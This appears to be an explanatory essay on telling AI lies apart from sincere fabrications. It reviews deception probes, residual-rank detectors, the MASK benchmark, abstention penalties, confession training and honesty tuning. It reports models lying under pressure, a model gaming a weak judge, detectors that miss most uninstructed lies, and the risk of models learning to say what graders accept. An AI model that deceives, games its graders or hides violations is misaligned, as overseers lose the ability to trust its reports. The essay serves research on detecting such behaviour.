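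By this definition, a stable fabrication would almost automatically count as a default belief, because the assistant repeats it across samples. A character that corrected the fabrication would count as lying. The definition can't distinguish the belief account from the association account, but von Klinski and colleagues didn't need it to, because they discarded every question the assistant answered wrong.

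In the first version of the test, a probe could succeed just by detecting which system prompt was in the model's context. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt and scored them again. They also built a set of questions on which the true answer violates an instruction. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

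| What researchers trained the probe on | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth disobeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
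| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because its training data included questions where answering truthfully meant going against the instructions. Its result with the character's prompt is more impressive. The other probes had evidently learned, at least in part, to treat answers that follow the instructions as honest.

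A stable fabrication usually follows the user's instructions. The user asks for a source, and the model supplies one that it assigns high probability. A probe that responds to instruction-following or to probability would not flag the citation, whether or not the model believed the paper existed, so we can't take the absence of a flag as evidence that the model was sincere.

A deception probe can also flag text that isn't deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a baseline probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, possibly because people expect a spokesperson to protect the company.

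### Detectors tested on honest mistakes

Cooney and colleagues' prompted test has a gap similar to the role-play test's. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, which is sensible for collecting lies but excludes sincere errors. They also set their thresholds on ordinary answers, so the 1 percent false alarm rate is weak evidence about what happens when a model is honestly wrong.

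Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, compares lies with honest mistakes directly. The detector uses a property of the hidden states called residual rank:

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

Each singular value measures how strongly the hidden states for a piece of text extend along one direction. If the eight largest add up to 90 and all of them add up to 100, the residual rank is 0.10. A higher residual rank means the states spread over more directions, which Nyoma interprets as a conflict between the answer and the model's knowledge.

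In the first experiment, Nyoma trained a copy of GPT-2, a small, old model, to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word. A second copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. The average residual rank was 0.165 for the first copy's wrong answers, 0.077 for the naive liar's, and 0.076 for the first copy's right answers. On this measure, the naive liar's wrong answers resembled the first copy's right ones, as we would expect if the naive liar believed them. However, the trigger word appeared only in prompts for the first copy's wrong answers, so it may explain some of the difference. GPT-2 may also have known some of the facts before Nyoma trained it to get them wrong.

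The second experiment used newer models without training them further. For Phi-3-mini, residual rank averaged 0.117 for right answers, 0.198 for hallucinations and 0.300 for lies told on instruction. The three groups did not overlap, so a well-placed threshold would separate every lie from every hallucination.

The result depends heavily on where the threshold is set, though. A threshold that flagged 1 percent of Phi-3-mini's right answers would have fallen below the scores of all the hallucinations, so the detector would have called every hallucination a lie. Testing the detector only on lies and right answers would not have revealed this.

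Residual rank also seems to rise with uncertainty. In the smallest newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinations averaged 0.208 and right answers averaged 0.176 in the same comparison. Nyoma did not select the hallucinations for stability. Models give stable fabrications with more confidence, so those might score closer to right answers. The samples were also small, with only 34 lies from Phi-3-mini.

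### How false alarms change a detector's worth

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are true and honest, 900 are false but sincere, and 100 are lies. Suppose also that a detector flags 80 percent of the lies and 1 percent of the true answers. On a test that contains only lies and true answers, the detector's balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.99) / 2, or about 0.90.

How useful it is depends on a rate that this test doesn't measure, the share of sincere falsehoods that it flags.

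| Sincere falsehoods flagged | Total flags | Share of all flags that are lies | Share of flagged falsehoods that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (9) | 179 | 45% | 90% |
| 10% (90) | 260 | 31% | 47% |
| 40% (360) | 530 | 15% | 18% |
| 80% (720) | 890 | 9% | 10% |

The last column applies to someone who has already looked up a citation and found that it doesn't exist. Before the detector runs, the chance that the citation is a lie is 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. A flag from the detector in the first row raises that chance to 90 percent, but a flag from the one in the last row leaves it at 10 percent, because that detector flags lies and honest mistakes equally often. It would still be a decent fact checker, since it flags 800 of the 1,000 falsehoods, but anyone who took its flags to mean lying would be wrong nine times out of ten even when the statement was false.

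The absence of a flag can be equally uninformative. With the detector in the first row, a false answer that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being a lie (20 of 911). If the detector caught only 5 percent of lies, as the Apollo probe may have done on the trained models, the chance would be 9.6 percent, almost the same as before the check. Detection rates this low also occur without special training. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated prompted lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9 percent of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without being instructed to lie, and 2 percent of those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

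Researchers could measure the missing rate by comparing how often the detector flags true answers with how often it flags equally probable stable fabrications that the model relies on elsewhere. Equal rates would suggest that the detector doesn't confuse sincere error with lying, provided it also catches lies established by other evidence. If it flagged the fabrications more often, researchers couldn't tell from its scores alone whether it was responding to falsity, to uncertainty, or to the model not believing the fabrications after all.

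## What this means for honesty training

Developers who want a trustworthy model want it to say what it believes and to have true beliefs, two aims that are easy to confuse. If a model believes that the fabricated paper "Marsh and Oduya (2009)" is real, it is sincere when it cites it, so training that rewards only sincerity does not discourage the citation.

### Scoring honesty apart from accuracy

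*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately, using 1,500 test cases. A typical case concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. They judge honesty by comparing the answer under pressure with this belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

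| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same false claim each time | The same false claim | Honest | Inaccurate |
| The right answer each time | A false claim | Lie | Accurate |
| The same false claim each time | The right answer | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Answers that disagree | Anything | No belief, so no lie | No belief |

A model that always repeats its stable fabrications could get a perfect honesty score, whether it believes them or only produces them by association. The indirect questions test belief better, but only some cases include them.

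Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so larger models knew more but lied more often under pressure. The scoring may exaggerate the decline in honesty. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all cases in which the model lies, so a case without a consistent belief counts in the model's favour, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. For example, if two models each lie in half of the cases in which they have a belief, but one has a belief in 60 percent of cases and the other in 90 percent, they score 0.70 and 0.55.

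Ren and colleagues also tried to make two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised their scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, respectively. Training that moved their hidden states towards those produced by instructions to be honest raised them by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither method gives a model new facts, so we shouldn't expect either to remove a fabrication that the model believes.

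### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

Many fabrications are guesses, and common ways of scoring models encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

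They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. For an answer with credence c,

expected score = c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when the credence c is above the threshold t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The table shows the expected score for a guess with credence 0.4 and for a fabrication the model holds with credence 0.95.

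| Threshold | Penalty | Guess at 0.4 | Fabrication at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | +0.5 |

With a penalty of 3, the model should withhold the guess and assert the fabrication. It will lose 3 points for the fabrication, but it can't know that in advance. A threshold above 0.95 would make it withhold the fabrication, along with every true claim it holds with the same credence. If its credences are well calibrated, it would withhold 95 true claims for every 5 false ones.

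The effect of training with such a penalty also depends on the model's calibration. If 95 percent of the claims a model holds with 95 percent confidence are true, asserting them earns 0.8 points on average, so training will reinforce asserting them. If only 60 percent are true, asserting them loses 0.6 points on average, so training should make the model less confident or more willing to abstain. The second case may be common, since Huang and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the number of confident wrong answers. Penalties could therefore remove many fabrications that began as guesses, but they would do much less to correct a well-calibrated model's occasional false beliefs.

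Kalai and colleagues describe causes of error that support the same conclusion. When facts follow no learnable pattern, as with birthdays, a base model's error rate on them should be at least the share that appear only once in its training data. Those errors come from missing knowledge, so abstaining is the right response. Models also copy errors from their training text. Abstention scoring doesn't target these, although Kalai and colleagues note that post-training already reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

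A developer can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report that training with only right-or-wrong rewards often worsens calibration. They had models state a numerical confidence after reasoning, and added a Brier score to the reward. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, a reward of this kind is

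reward = a − (q − a)²

A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.4 earns −0.16, and one given with 0.95 earns about −0.90. The model earns the most on average by reporting its real credence. Damani and colleagues found that this training improved both accuracy and calibration. However, a model that sincerely believes a false claim with 0.95 confidence would still report 0.95.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) measures restraint directly. Its 3,000 questions concern invented entities, events after a model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. It combines three scores: how often the model abstains or hedges, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy when it does answer. The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14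 models, although nearly all of them could extract information from a document almost perfectly. An unhedged fabrication lowers this score whether or not the model believes it, while MASK counts a consistently repeated fabrication as honest.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal tuning trains a model to decline the questions it gets wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained two copies of LLaMA-3-8B this way. One learned from 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, which depend little on the subject of the question, and the other from 1,000 associated hallucinations, which depend heavily on it. For both copies, they replaced the wrong answers with refusals and added 1,000 correct answers for the model to keep. They then tested each copy on 200 new questions of each kind.

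| Trained to refuse | Refused unassociated hallucinations | Refused associated hallucinations | Refused correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated hallucinations | 23.5% | 33% | Shown only in a chart |

The first copy refused questions that had produced associated hallucinations about as often as questions answered correctly. The gap was 1.5 points, well within chance for 200 questions in each group. The rule the copy had learned for recognising its guesses classed associated hallucinations as knowledge. This fits both the belief account and Cheang and colleagues' explanation that the hidden states mainly reflect recall.

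Training the second copy directly on associated hallucinations hardly helped, and it refused only 33 percent of new ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the hidden states, which gives the model no common pattern to learn. More training might help, since they made only one pass over the data and changed few parameters.

The first copy's refusal rates also show how such training changes the errors that remain. Suppose those rates held for all 12,293 prompts in the study and the model's other answers stayed the same.

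| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 2,472 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,012 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 1,329 |
| Share of given answers that are correct | 29% | 51% |
| Share of errors that are associated | 16% | 43% |

The model would become much more reliable when it answers, but a larger share of its remaining errors would be hard to detect with probes and confidence scores. On a benchmark that gives no credit for abstaining, its score would fall by 29.5 percent, so developers who compete on such benchmarks have a reason not to train models this way.

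### Training a model to confess

Another approach trains the model to report what was wrong with its answer instead of changing the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this report only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

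Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare confession training to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the word counts wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not complied.

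On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in 40 percent of cases, it would have failed to confess about one time in nine when it did so.

Almost all of these misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore seems to leave little deliberate concealment in these tests, but it can't make a model report an error it hasn't noticed. A model that knows it invented a source, or is unsure whether the source exists, has something to confess. But if it believes the Marsh and Oduya paper exists, it can honestly report that it followed the instruction to cite real sources.

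A model's confessions can improve without becoming more honest, because the model may only be checking its work more carefully. Checking can expose some sincere errors, such as a wrong word count. To catch an invented paper, the model would need something to check against, such as a library catalogue.

One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that confessions can stay accurate when the main answers get worse. The researchers used a weak model to compute the rewards for both answers and confessions. The main model learned to exploit the weak judge with answers that looked better than they were, while its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that an account supported by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one. This explains why a model might stop hiding a violation it knows about, but it doesn't give new information to a model that believes its fabrication.

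*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the idea of a separate report further by putting an "honest persona" only in a small set of added weights, which researchers switch off while the model writes its main answer. Training the persona therefore can't change the main answers. The persona still runs on the same underlying network, so it will probably share any false belief stored there. The paper also describes an earlier method in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives.

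### Honesty training for models that lie

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that tested honesty techniques in five settings where models make statements they believe to be false, according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. General honesty training raised the share of honest responses from 27 to 65 percent. When the models were asked separately whether they had lied, their judgements distinguished lies from honest statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

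The failures in this study should, by design, come from concealment, and the models' ability to recognise many of their lies suggests that they still had the truth available. But some of the remaining 35 percent could be sincere. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to make a false claim may come to believe it. An honesty technique would then appear to fail even though the model was already saying what it believed.

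The increase from 27 to 65 percent is therefore weak evidence about stable fabrications. To find out whether the same training affects them, researchers could apply it to an ordinary model and count how many fabrications the model withdraws. They would also need to count how many equally confident true answers it withdraws, since the training may just make the model more hesitant.

### The risk of grading by outside truth

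If sincerity isn't enough, developers can grade answers against the facts, but this could teach a model to say true things it believes are false. Suppose a developer looks up every citation in a catalogue and penalises the model whenever it cites Marsh and Oduya. The model could come to believe that the paper doesn't exist, or it could keep believing that it does and learn to say what the grader accepts. Its answers would look the same either way, but in the second case the model would believe its true statement "that paper doesn't exist" is false, so the statement can be a lie on the traditional definition.

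The larger worry is that the model learns this as a general policy. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* argues that training can't distinguish a model that tells the truth from one that says what the grader thinks is true, because both earn the same reward whenever the grader is right. Suppose the grader is wrong about 20 of 1,000 questions, and the model has false beliefs about another 50. The grader accepts 930 answers if the model always says what it believes, and all 1,000 if it always says what the grader believes. Training then favours the second policy, and on 20 questions it rewards the model for saying something it knows is false.

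However, the model can only benefit from this if it can tell what the grader will accept. It often can for a popular misconception, because people write both the mistaken claim and the correction. But a model that believes an obscure invented paper is real has no reason to expect the grader to disagree. The danger is therefore greatest for disputed or widely discussed claims, where a model can track what people say separately from what it believes.

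Some evidence suggests that the habit may not spread far. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had nearly the same effects on later behaviour as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew made them only slightly more dishonest on unrelated tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment tested models taught to say false things, not models that learn to say true things they disbelieve. More capable models may also be better at predicting a grader.

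### Correcting the belief itself

A developer can reduce the conflict by giving the model evidence against the fabrication. If a search doesn't find Marsh and Oduya in any catalogue, the model can sincerely report that the paper probably doesn't exist. Cheang and colleagues also recommend fact-checking tools or retrieval for errors that hidden states don't reveal. In experiments by Tran and by Xu and colleagues, giving models documents corrected many errors, including confident ones.

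Retrieval helps only when the model searches, and a confident model may not search. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary benchmarks still reward guessing. The correction also lasts only while the retrieved document is in the conversation, so the stored claim can return in the next conversation.

Retraining could make the correction permanent. Slocum and colleagues' method of training on varied documents could teach a model true claims as well as false ones. To correct a fabricated paper on voles' sleep, the documents could describe the real research and explain which sources exist. Penalising the title alone might teach the model to avoid those words and invent another paper.

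To check whether retraining changed the belief or only the answer, researchers could repeat the tests that separate a lie from a mistaken belief. If the model has stopped citing Marsh and Oduya but still recommends Oduya as an expert on vole sleep, some of the old claim remains.

Honesty is useful even when a model's beliefs are wrong. In a 2026 post on lie detection, Anthropic notes that operators can act on false beliefs that a model holds openly. If the model states its fabrication plainly and reports its real confidence, someone can look up the paper it cites and correct the model. If training has taught it to hide the claim from graders, the false belief may still influence its recommendations without appearing in any answer the graders check.
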